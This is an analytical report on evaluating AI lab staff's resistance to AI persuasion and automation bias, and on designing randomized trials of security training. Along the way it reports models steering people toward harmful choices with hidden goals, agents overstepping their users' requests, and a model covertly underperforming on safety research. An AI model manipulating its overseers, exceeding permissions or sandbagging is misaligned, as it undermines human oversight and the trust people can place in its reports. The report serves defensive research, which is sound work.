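A model can persuade an employee to do something she would otherwise have refused, such as copying a file out of protected storage because the approved route is slow. Her manipulation susceptibility is how likely she is to act against policy or her own judgement when a person or an AI system tries to steer her. She can also approve a harmful request without being persuaded, because the last 200 were fine. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its record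 justifies.

A model may mislead staff without having a hostile goal, because it is mistaken or is following instructions that an attacker hid in a file it read. Some researchers also worry about models that pursue goals of their own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government treat such models as insider risks, as the EU Code already does.

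### How far an AI system can move people

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a trial in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If this holds at work, a model is more likely to persuade an engineer with many plausible claims, some of them false, than with flattery. A course would then do better to teach staff to check one or two claims than to watch the model's tone.

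People lose little by changing a political opinion, but AI systems can also steer decisions. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either an AI model or a human who earned money for succeeding, and the model was more persuasive in both directions. In an experiment that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites as evidence of covert steering, Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss a financial or an emotional decision with an AI agent. In the financial decisions, 62 percent of those whose agent had a hidden goal moved towards a harmful option, compared with 36 percent of those with a neutral agent. In the emotional decisions, the shares were 42 and 13 percent. A third agent, which had both a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics, did no better than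 the one with only the hidden goal.

These participants were members of the public with no rule to follow and little to lose. An engineer has more reason to resist a request she knows breaks policy, but she has also worked with the same model for months and usually found it right. No published trial appears to have tested staff at a frontier AI developer, so nobody knows which influence is stronger.

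### How developers test their own models

The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. Google DeepMind has published its method in detail in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. Some conversations used a version of the model instructed to manipulate, while others used one given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards participants rated the topic again and decided whether to act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

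The model was more persuasive than the cards on investments, less consistently so on policy, and least so on supplements. In the policy conversations, 30 percent of its replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, and 9 percent when it was not, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. The manipulative cues, like the extra tactics in Sabour's experiment, seem to have added little to a one-sided argument.

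Such a test measures the model and doesn't show whether a company's training works. A lab's staff may be just as easy to persuade as before, even if its new model scores better than its old one. Developers also treat the risk differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

A lab could still reuse DeepMind's design by having trained and untrained staff talk to the same model, with the same hidden goal, about a decision they might face at work, such as whether a dummy project deserves an exemption from a storage rule. The effect of the course is the difference in how far the model sways each group. DeepMind told its participants the truth afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz, and a lab that deceives its own employees should do at least as much.

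### Approving because the last request was fine

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether people notice a harmful request. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the request. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

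The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to protect than a lab's engineers. The fall over a session may also overstate fatigue, because people who reach their fiftieth request quickly may be the ones who never read them. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, which caught 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but users in ordinary work refuse about 3 percent of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their 13.6 percent reflects only a little judgement.

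Most requests are harmless, so approving 97 percent of them is not careless in itself. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People seem to scrutinise a plan because they care about the result, and treat a request to run a command as an interruption.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. That is a bad sign for courses built on frightening stories, although heavy users probably both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026),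 which drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that scrutiny also varied with trust, time pressure and the stakes of the task.

Sending difficult cases to a person helps only if the person decides well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. In one version, an automated reviewer let safe actions through and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. People who decided on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. Participants in all versions said they felt in control, so a survey would not have revealed the problem.

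Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, and that the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. But in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if they liked AI or if correcting them took extra effort. Earlier research also found that people miss more errors when a system is almost always right. Lab staff tend to like AI and have very good models, so their expertise may not protect them.

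The closest evidence on training comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, where students learn to work with AI and to question it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets and 702 people of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice that was sometimes wrong, and let them change their answers. When an AI system gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the other group. Both groups failed to follow correct advice equally often.

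Encouragingly, the cadets had not simply become more suspicious of AI. But they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, they had also done better in the practice round, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group. We therefore can't tell from this study how much of the gap came from their training.

### Whether people can learn to resist

A short warning can immediately reduce how much an AI model persuades people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that usually argued against their view. Some first read a few sentences warning that AI models may be instructed to persuade and may select their facts. The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48 percent, and their general trust in AI did not fall measurably. Telling them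 which side the model would take had no additional effect.

The effect may be smaller than that headline figure. In the pooled results, people who weren't warned moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that by about 2 points, though this varied widely between topics. The warning also came immediately before the conversation, and the measurement immediately after. It worked as a reminder, like the emails in the Swiss phishing trial, and the experiment doesn't show whether a course would still protect people six months later.

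Researchers have studied inoculation as a way to give people longer-lasting protection. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s. People are shown a weakened example of a manipulative argument and told how it works, so that they recognise the real thing later. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that people who received this treatment were 0.43 standard deviations more resistant than people who received none. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, notes that the protection extended to arguments the treatment had not covered.

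Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues applied inoculation to online misinformation. In their game Bad News, players play someone who spreads false stories. The researchers also made 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and YouTube showed them as advertisements to about 5.4 million people. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising a technique in a test question than people who had not seen the videos. The gain was small, but the viewers were ordinary users who had not volunteered to learn anything.

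The protection fades unless something refreshes it. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that the effect of Bad News lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but was no longer detectable after two months without testing. In a larger set of experiments in 2025, the effects of texts and videos lasted about a month, the game's effect faded sooner, and a short refresher helped.

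Critics have argued that inoculation makes people distrust everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed trials of inoculation games in 2023 and found that players had mostly become more likely to call headlines false, including true ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that a later meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants found better discernment and no general distrust. This is much stronger evidence, but it averages over many treatments, so a particular course could still cause general distrust. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at judging truth only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

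Nearly all of the research on inoculation concerns headlines and social media posts. In a conversation with a model, good advice and manipulation come mixed together, often within a minute of each other, and nobody has established that inoculation carries over to that setting. Changing the procedure may work better against automation bias than a lesson. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes research showing that people rely less on an AI system's answer if they have to commit to their own first. A lab can build that step into its review software so that staff do not have to remember it.

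### Four measures for staff who review AI work

**The share of planted errors that reviewers catch** is the most useful measure. The lab changes the text of an agent's request or adds a known mistake to its output, makes sure that nothing harmful can run, and records whether the reviewer stops it. The errors should be rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated baggage scans missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. If each reviewer handles 40 requests a day and the lab plants an error in one of every 200, each reviewer will see one planted error a week, and 100 reviewers will produce 400 results in four weeks.

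The errors should also resemble those that agents make. Anthropic has collected 52 real cases of its own agents overstepping, from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The ones flagged later matter most for a test, because a test that used only errors caught at the time would be too easy. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a skipped check. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

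Evaluators should report the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject alongside the catch rate, just as they should report wrongly refused requests alongside refusals of staged callers. They need outputs that a second expert has already checked, and a written rule about what agents may do. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The study counted the call as overreach because the user had not asked for it, but many people would call it good service.

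Evaluators can test resistance to persuasion with a staged session in which an AI agent asks an employee to let it read a restricted dummy folder. If she refuses, the agent gives further reasons from a fixed script. The evaluator records whether she gives in, after how many attempts, and whether she refers the request to the person authorized to grant exceptions. In some sessions the reasons should be good, so that referring the request is right and a flat refusal holds up legitimate work.

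**Review time** is easy to log but hard to interpret, because a long review may only mean that the employee stepped away. It is best for catching impossibly short reviews, such as an approval of 400 lines of code after five seconds. Evaluators can also compare each reviewer's median time on risky and routine requests, because someone who reads the requests will slow down for the risky ones. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per action when they decided on all 18.

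### A worked example with both kinds of error

Suppose a lab tries two courses on reviewing agents' work, and each group of reviewers sees 200 planted errors and 2,000 correct outputs. The untrained group's rates are close to those in Yan's study, where people who decided on every action stopped 59.6 percent of the overreach and 5.9 percent of the actions the task required. The other figures are invented.

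| | Planted errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 120 (60%) | 120 (6%) | 1.81 |
| Course A | 150 (75%) | 300 (15%) | 1.71 |
| Course B | 150 (75%) | 120 (6%) | 2.23 |

The last column uses a formula from signal detection theory, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate). The function z turns a share into its position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 75 percent becomes 0.67. A reviewer who guesses scores 0, and a higher score means she is better at telling harmful from harmless. Course A raised the catch rate by 15 points, but its d′ is no better than the untrained group's, and the small gap between the two is well within chance. Its reviewers had only become more suspicious, as the critics of inoculation feared. Course B's reviewers became better at telling harmful from harmless.

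Course A could still be worth having. Suppose agents make 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are harmful. Untrained reviewers let 40 of the harmful requests through. Reviewers who took Course A let 25 through, but they also reject about 9,000 more harmless requests, or 600 for each extra harmful one they stop. If each of those rejections takes five minutes of work, stopping one more harmful request takes 50 hours. That is justified if the request would have sent model weights out of the company, but not if it would have deleted a test folder.

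Staff may lose patience with the delay that permission requests cause and turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. An evaluator should therefore count how many staff turn the requests off after each course, because reviewers who do so drop out of the test and their misses are no longer counted.

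## Designing a comparison that can show an effect

A catch rate or a report rate measures how staff behave today. To tell whether a course changed that behaviour, a lab also needs a control group of comparable staff who get the training later or not at all.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Many employers compare staff with their own earlier results. In a phishing programme at 20 European companies, which had no untrained group, Tóth and colleagues recorded the lowest failure rate, 2.8 percent, in August. The companies had a compulsory holiday period in July and August, and staff ignored many of the messages or opened them only when they came back. New employees, who joined mainly in May and in late summer or early autumn, made up less than 10 percent of the workforce in those periods but about 25 percent of the failures. A lab with the same calendar could run an ineffective course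 in June and still see a low failure rate in August.

Chance can produce an improvement too. Suppose a lab stages 100 calls a month and staff have a constant 10 percent chance of failing each one. About one month in 14 will have at least 15 failures by chance alone, and a year is more likely than not to include such a month. If management responds to the bad month by buying a course, failures will probably fall to about 10 the next month, a drop of about a third, even if the course has no effect.

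### Drawing lots for the course

Random assignment solves both problems. The lab randomly picks half its staff to take the course and tests both halves in the same weeks. Careful and careless people, new hires and people on holiday are split roughly evenly between the groups, and a news story about a spy reaches both groups at the same time. Any gap between their results beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of the course.

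In a company of a few thousand people, the easiest version is to train one half in March and the other in September. Everyone takes the course within the year, so the lab still meets a yearly training rule and has six months to compare the two halves. A delay of a few months might also have given the American financial firm a control group much larger than the 462 people it had, if its legal deadlines allowed one.

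One objection is that half the staff go without the training's protection for six months. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* states the principle medical researchers use, that when the main purpose of a roll-out is to measure its effect, only real doubt about the benefit justifies making people wait. The phishing trials give good reason for doubt about awareness courses. There is no such doubt about teaching a rule that staff must know before they can handle model weights, so the lab should teach the rule to everyone and randomize only who gets the extra practice.

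The lab also has to keep people in their randomly assigned groups when it compares results, even if they skipped the course or paid no attention. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes an experiment that did not do this. Four students phoned 48 staff at a Dutch university, said that the employee's computer was sending spam, and asked the employee to download and run a program. Some departments, picked at random, had earlier received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a reminder. But the researchers counted only the people who remembered the material as trained, and moved the others to the control group, which grew to 26 of the 48. People who forget a leaflet may also be less careful on the phone, so moving them could make the leaflet look effective even if it had no effect.

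### How many people it takes

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two failure rates:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the course and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which is the chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists.

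For a fall from 10 to 8.3 percent, about the size of the gain at the Californian hospital, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0761) ÷ 0.000289, or about 4,500 people per group. For a fall from 10 to 5 percent, it gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

A lab with 3,000 staff can put 1,500 in each group. With one test, the smallest drop from a 10 percent failure rate that it can reliably detect is about 3 points. If the course lowers failures by 1.7 points, the lab has only a little more than a one-in-three chance of a significant result. When the result is not significant, the lab should report the range of effects consistent with its data. If both groups fail 10 percent of the time, that range runs from about 2 points better to 2 points worse, which rules out a large benefit but not one like the hospital's.

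Using messages that are harder to spot may reduce the number of people the test needs. If a course prevents 17 percent of failures whatever the message, a message that fools 30 percent of untrained staff requires about 1,200 people per group instead of 4,500. But at the hospital, training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the most convincing message, so a lab can't assume its course will work equally well on harder messages.

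Testing several versions of a course also requires more people. Ho and colleagues planned their trial to detect a 5-point difference with 90 percent power, and allowed for failure rates as high as 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest. They needed 2,095 people per group for a single comparison, and 2,693 once they had tightened the significance threshold to compare three kinds of training. A lab with 3,000 staff could not fill even two groups of 2,095, so it would do better to test one course against one control group.

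### Keeping the groups apart

If only half of a team takes a course, the other half hears about it from colleagues. Suppose the course would cut failures from 10 to 5 percent, but a quarter of the control group learns the lesson this way. The control group then fails 8.75 percent of the time. The lab needs about 710 people per group instead of 430 to detect the difference, and it will still underestimate the course's effect.

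The lab can instead assign whole teams at random, but it will need more people. Teammates share a manager and habits, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten people from ten teams. Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample by a design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a team and ρ is the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0.02, teams of ten raise the required sample from 430 people to about 510, which is still better than letting the groups mix, while departments of 50 raise it to about 850, which is worse than letting them mix.

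Nobody has published ρ for security behaviour at a lab, but a lab can estimate it from its old phishing logs. Such estimates are uncertain, so the lab should plan with a somewhat higher value. If team sizes vary widely, the trial needs even more people. Pairing similar teams, such as two help-desk shifts, and randomizing within each pair can offset part of this increase. If the paired teams' results have a correlation of 0.3, a trial without pairs needs about 43 percent more people for the same precision.

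The number of teams matters more than the number of people in them. The Dutch experiment drew its 48 staff from nine research groups, so each condition had perhaps three groups. A lab that trains its London office and compares it with its San Francisco office has one cluster in each condition, so it can't separate the effect of the course from other differences between the two cities, however many people work there.

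Staff also warn each other about the tests. Tóth and colleagues split their participants at random into 30 groups, which made colleagues in one department less likely to be discussing the same message. The Dutch callers made all their calls on one Monday and asked each person afterwards whether anyone had mentioned the calls to them. Nobody had been warned. A lab can measure the warnings by sending half of each team a message on Monday and the other half the same message on Thursday. If the Thursday group fails less often, people warned each other. If the gap is bigger in trained teams, the course has taught people to alert their colleagues. In a trial that assigned individuals to training, those warnings would also have helped untrained colleagues, making the course look less effective.

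### Training everyone in stages

A security team that teaches in person can't reach 3,000 people in one month, but it can turn the staggered schedule into an experiment by choosing at random which teams go first. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes this arrangement, in which every group eventually gets the training but in random order. In the invented example below, four waves of teams start the course in successive quarters, and everyone receives the same test message in a given quarter. The figures are failure rates in percent, and a dagger marks waves that have taken the course.

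| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave A | 15 | 8† | 16† | 4† | 8† |
| Wave B | 15 | 10 | 16† | 4† | 8† |
| Wave C | 15 | 10 | 20 | 4† | 8† |
| Wave D | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 8† |

The course prevents a fifth of failures. Wave A's failure rate fell from 15 to 8 when it took the course, while wave B's rose from 10 to 16, so the course looks very effective in one wave and harmful in the other. Both changes come mostly from differences in the messages between quarters. Comparing waves within the same quarter, down a column, gives the right answer. In each quarter from the second to the fourth, the trained waves fail a fifth less often than the untrained ones.

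An analysis that also uses each team's changes over time can be more efficient than a single comparison of trained and untrained teams, because each team serves partly as its own control. But it gives misleading results if the analyst ignores trends unrelated to the training. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found that, of ten published trials, one had not accounted for such trends and only six reported how the outcome changed over time. In *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review of 85 reports, 71 gave a sample-size calculation but only 59 had allowed for people belonging to groups.

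A staged roll-out suits a lab that has to phase in its training anyway. If the lab could train everyone at once, the March and September lottery is simpler and keeps half the staff on each side for the whole comparison. In the staged version, only quarter 3 has an even split, and by quarter 5 no untrained staff remain for comparison. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* advises against telling teams their date long in advance, although in practice they may need time to prepare.

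### Testing the same people more than once

A lab that can't find more people can send each of them more messages. But eight results from one employee give less information than one result from each of eight employees, because some people click more than others whatever the message. At the American university, staff who had clicked on the previous message were about 11 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. That difference, 0.11, is roughly the correlation between two results from the same person.

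With a correlation of 0.11 between results from the same employee, sending eight messages to each of 1,500 people gives 12,000 results that carry about as much information as 12,000 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.11), or 6,800, independent ones. If training has no effect, an analyst who treats all 12,000 as independent will still find one about 14 percent of the time instead of 5. The usual remedy is a statistical model that gives each employee a separate baseline, as Ho and colleagues used.

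Even after this discount, eight messages lower the smallest detectable fall from about 3 points to 1.4 with 1,500 people in each group, enough to detect an effect like the hospital's. If the lab assigns whole teams of ten, with ρ at 0.02, they lower it only from 3.1 points to 1.9, because more messages average out chance variation in each person's responses but not lasting differences between teams.

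The lab should rotate the messages, as the hospital did, so that people get them in different orders. Otherwise the result may apply to only one kind of lure. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking on the next message by about 4 percentage points if the two share no persuasion tactics, and by about 11 points if they use the same ones. Two similar lures in a row will therefore make clickers seem more prone to repeat clicking than they are. Both groups should see the same plain error message after a click, unless the lab is evaluating the page shown at that point, because otherwise the test will train the control group.

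### Why leaks cannot be the test

Management cares about leaks, but a count of zero leaks is weak evidence that a course works. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains how medical researchers treat a count of zero. If none of n patients had a side effect, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3 ÷ n. The same rule works for years. If a lab has had no known leak in the three years since it introduced a course, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to one leak a year, since at that rate a lab has a 5 percent chance of going three years without one.

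This is an upper limit on the rate, not a prediction of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies to drug side effects can make some of them look more common than they are. The limit can also be too low if some events go unnoticed, so reviewers of side effects have to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If a lab would notice only half of its leaks, three years with no detected leaks are compatible with two leaks a year.

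Comparing two leak rates is harder still. The formula resembles the one for failure rates:

years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

*Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* used a sample-size formula for comparing two rates to plan a trial in Ethiopia, where diarrhea was common enough to keep the required sample manageable. Suppose a lab has 0.5 leaks a year and training halves that to 0.25. The formula multiplies 7.84 by the sum of the two rates and divides by the square of their difference. That gives 7.84 × 0.75 ÷ 0.0625, or about 94 years of observation with the training and another 94 without it.

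Adding companies doesn't make the trial practical. Labs leak at different rates for reasons unrelated to training, and Rutterford and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this. If the true rates vary between companies with a standard deviation of half the average, and each company is observed for ten years, the trial needs 21 companies with the course and 21 without. Even with unlimited observation time, it would need 11 of each, or 22 in total, which is more than the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter had in mind.

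Each company could instead train half its own staff, which removes differences between companies from the comparison. This would take about 188 company-years of data, or 19 years with ten companies, and by then both the models and the course would have changed.

Effects on frequent minor events are easier to detect. If a lab logs 100 careless exposures a year, such as keys in code or documents shared too widely, and randomly chooses who takes the course, it can detect a halving of exposures in about 11 months. This assumes that the exposures are independent, so several by one engineer in the same week should count as one.

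### Linking the proxy to the harm

Minor exposures, failed test calls and clicks are only proxies for serious leaks, and an example from workplace safety shows why relying on them is risky. In the 1930s the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that this ratio was only an estimate, although people came to call it a law. A lab that prevents 300 careless exposures therefore can't conclude that it has prevented a theft.

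Incident reviews can show whether a proxy measures a behaviour that leads to incidents. For each leak or near miss, reviewers mark the points where an employee could have stopped it. Suppose a lab reviews 40 incidents and finds that a message or call deceived someone in four of them. Halving that kind of mistake would have prevented about two of the 40, however good the phishing-test results were, and the lab might do better to train people on sharing documents. Reviewers should do the marking before they learn who had taken the course, because it is easy in hindsight to find a moment when training would have helped.

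One lab may have too few serious incidents for a pattern to appear. Several labs that classify incidents the same way could learn which behaviours recur, and whether companies with high report rates tend to catch intruders earlier. Any link between report rates and earlier detection would be a correlation between companies, with the same weakness as the Korean figures on training hours and incidents.

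The strongest evidence short of a real theft comes from hiring attackers to steal a dummy file. They must be free to deceive employees as well as attack computers, and they shouldn't know which teams have taken the course. Each team should be targeted for the same number of days. The same people should attack trained and untrained teams in random order, because they learn the company's layout as they go.

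The main obstacle is the number of attacks needed. If the attackers reach the file in 60 percent of attempts against untrained teams and 30 percent against trained ones, the formula for failure rates gives about 40 attempts per group. Few labs would pay for 80 attacks lasting several weeks each, but eight labs could run ten apiece. A lab working alone can get more information from each attack by recording whether the attackers reached the file, how far they got, and how many hours passed before anyone reported them.

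Some people are more persuasive than others, so a test should use several attackers. In Bullee, Montoya and colleagues' *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, 31 people, following a script, visited 118 employees and asked for their office keys. With that many visitors, one unusually persuasive person can't determine the result.

### How long the effect lasts

In the Dutch phone experiment, 1 of 11 people who had received the leaflet a week before the call ran the program, compared with 6 of 11 who had received it two weeks before and 12 of 26 in the control group. Bullée and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns work only in the short term. They may be right, but the results would have looked different if a few people had decided differently, and the researchers had re-sorted the groups according to what participants remembered.

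Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed 409 employees of a German state surveying office who had attended a tutorial of three to four hours. The employees were better than before at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones immediately after the tutorial and four months later, but not significantly better after six months. Reminders then restored the skill, and the effect of those that used a video or interactive examples lasted at least another six months. The employees knew they were being tested and were judging screenshots, so the study shows how long they could recognise a fraudulent email when asked, and they may do worse during ordinary work.

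The date when a result stops being statistically significant is also a weak guide to when the effect ended. Suppose a course initially cuts failures from 10 to 5 percent, and half of that gain remains after six months. A test with 430 people per group will usually detect the full gain but will miss the remaining half about three times in four. The lab needs about 2,000 people per group to detect that half reliably, so later tests need more people than early ones.

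To measure how quickly the training's effect fades, the lab can randomly assign each trained employee to get a first test one, three, six or twelve months after the course. Each group gets the same test message on the same day as some staff who have not yet taken the course. Each round uses people who have not been tested before because a test also acts as a reminder. Regular testing prolonged the effect of the misinformation games, for example.

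Under the March and September plan, the comparison ends when the control group takes the course. The lab can then offer a refresher to a random half of everyone and compare the halves later. That answers the more practical question of whether the refresher is worth repeating. If the gap between the halves has closed after four months, a yearly refresher leaves staff without its benefit for most of the year. Repeating the same refresher more often may not help, though. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* argues that a single round of training is insufficient and that repeating the same message over and over is also ineffective.

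### Writing down the analysis in advance

An evaluator with a year of logs can count clicks, passwords, reports, fast reports and staged calls, and split each by department, seniority or month. If the course does nothing and she makes ten independent comparisons at 5 percent significance, she has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent effect. This can happen without any dishonesty if she keeps looking until a result seems interesting, and a security team that bought the course is more likely to be interested in results that favor it.

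The person running a trial can avoid choosing which result to report after seeing the data by writing a short plan before the first test and leaving a dated copy with someone outside the security team, such as internal audit. The plan names one main outcome, such as the share of staff who grant a staged caller's request within a working day. It also gives the test date, the number of people, the formula for the comparison and the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the course. Any other finding is treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

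The plan should also specify how to handle technical failures. In two months of the hospital trial, the email system quarantined nearly all the test messages to one control cohort, and the researchers excluded that cohort for the month in question. That was sensible, but a team that decides after seeing the results could choose whichever option makes the course look more effective. The plan can commit the lab to dropping a message from the analysis for every group if it fails to reach one of them.

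### What pooling the results would need

If five labs each put 900 people in a trained group and 900 in a control group, the combined groups would have 4,500 people each, enough to detect an effect like the hospital's with a single message. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum or a regulator such as the EU's AI Office could organise this, but neither is known to have done so.

Each lab would have to choose at random which of its own staff to train, because comparing a trained lab with an untrained one would measure the differences between the labs. The labs would also need to share one definition of failure and one set of test messages, which the coordinator should withhold until the day of the test so that nobody can teach to them. Each lab would have to commit, before seeing its result, to submitting it. Otherwise the labs whose training failed would withdraw, and the average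 would make the training look more effective than it is.

For one message, each lab needs to report only how many people were in each group and how many of them failed, without sharing names or logs. The coordinator calculates the difference in failure rates between the groups within each lab and publishes only the average across labs, weighted so that larger groups count for more, with its range of uncertainty. An average can still reveal a lab's result if few labs take part. With three labs, any two that share their results with each other can work out the third's, including how easily its staff can be fooled, so the coordinator would need either more participants or a binding promise from the labs not to share results.

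## Acting on the results and reporting them

A lab should decide before a trial what it will do with each possible result. The analysis plan already names the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the course, so the evaluator can compare that figure with the range of effects that fit the data. Suppose that range runs from 2 points better to 2 points worse. If the course needed a cut of at least 3 points to justify its cost, the lab can drop it. If a 1-point cut would have been enough, the trial is inconclusive, and the lab should test again with more messages per person or look for a cheaper course.

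The lab can also train fewer people. Hydari and colleagues argue that because employees differ in lasting ways, the people at risk need sustained attention, backed by technical safeguards. Choosing people by what they have access to makes more sense than sending everyone who fails a test on a longer course. In the Swiss trial, Lain and colleagues found that forcing the most susceptible staff through training did not significantly improve their results. If the 200 staff who have access to the weights practise for two hours each and the other 2,800 read a ten-minute briefing, the training takes about 870 hours of staff time, compared with 3,000 for an hour-long course for everyone.

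### Hardware keys and limits on access

The lab might do more good by spending some of the money on a technical control, such as hardware security keys. A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It creates a separate secret for each website address and uses that secret to sign a random challenge from the site. A fake login page has a different address, so the key has no matching secret and the employee has nothing useful to give away. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or laptop.

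Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. The claim was self-reported, had no comparison group and could not cover takeovers that nobody noticed, but the way the keys work makes it believable. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later described a similar system at the Department of Agriculture, which covered about 40,000 staff according to FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* explains that attackers can't get into an account even if the employee does what the fake message asks.

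Adoption is growing, though vendors' figures can overstate it. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations are deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff, a figure that includes companies that have barely started. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), from the login company Okta, measures actual use and puts phishing-resistant, passwordless login at 14.0 percent, up from 8.6 percent a year earlier. Microsoft began switching users who rely on text-message or voice codes to passkeys in September 2026, and will retire those codes in February 2027 (Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026)).

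Security keys protect only the login, so a caller posing as IT support can still persuade an employee who is already logged in to approve a malicious app. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a wave of this kind of phone fraud, during which attackers got into one of Google's own corporate databases on Salesforce, a customer-records service, in June 2025. Keys also leave gaps if some staff can't use them. According to CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, the Agriculture Department needed an alternative to the standard government ID card because seasonal workers couldn't get one and some laboratory staff worked where decontamination would destroy it. Vendor workers could be a similar gap at an AI lab.

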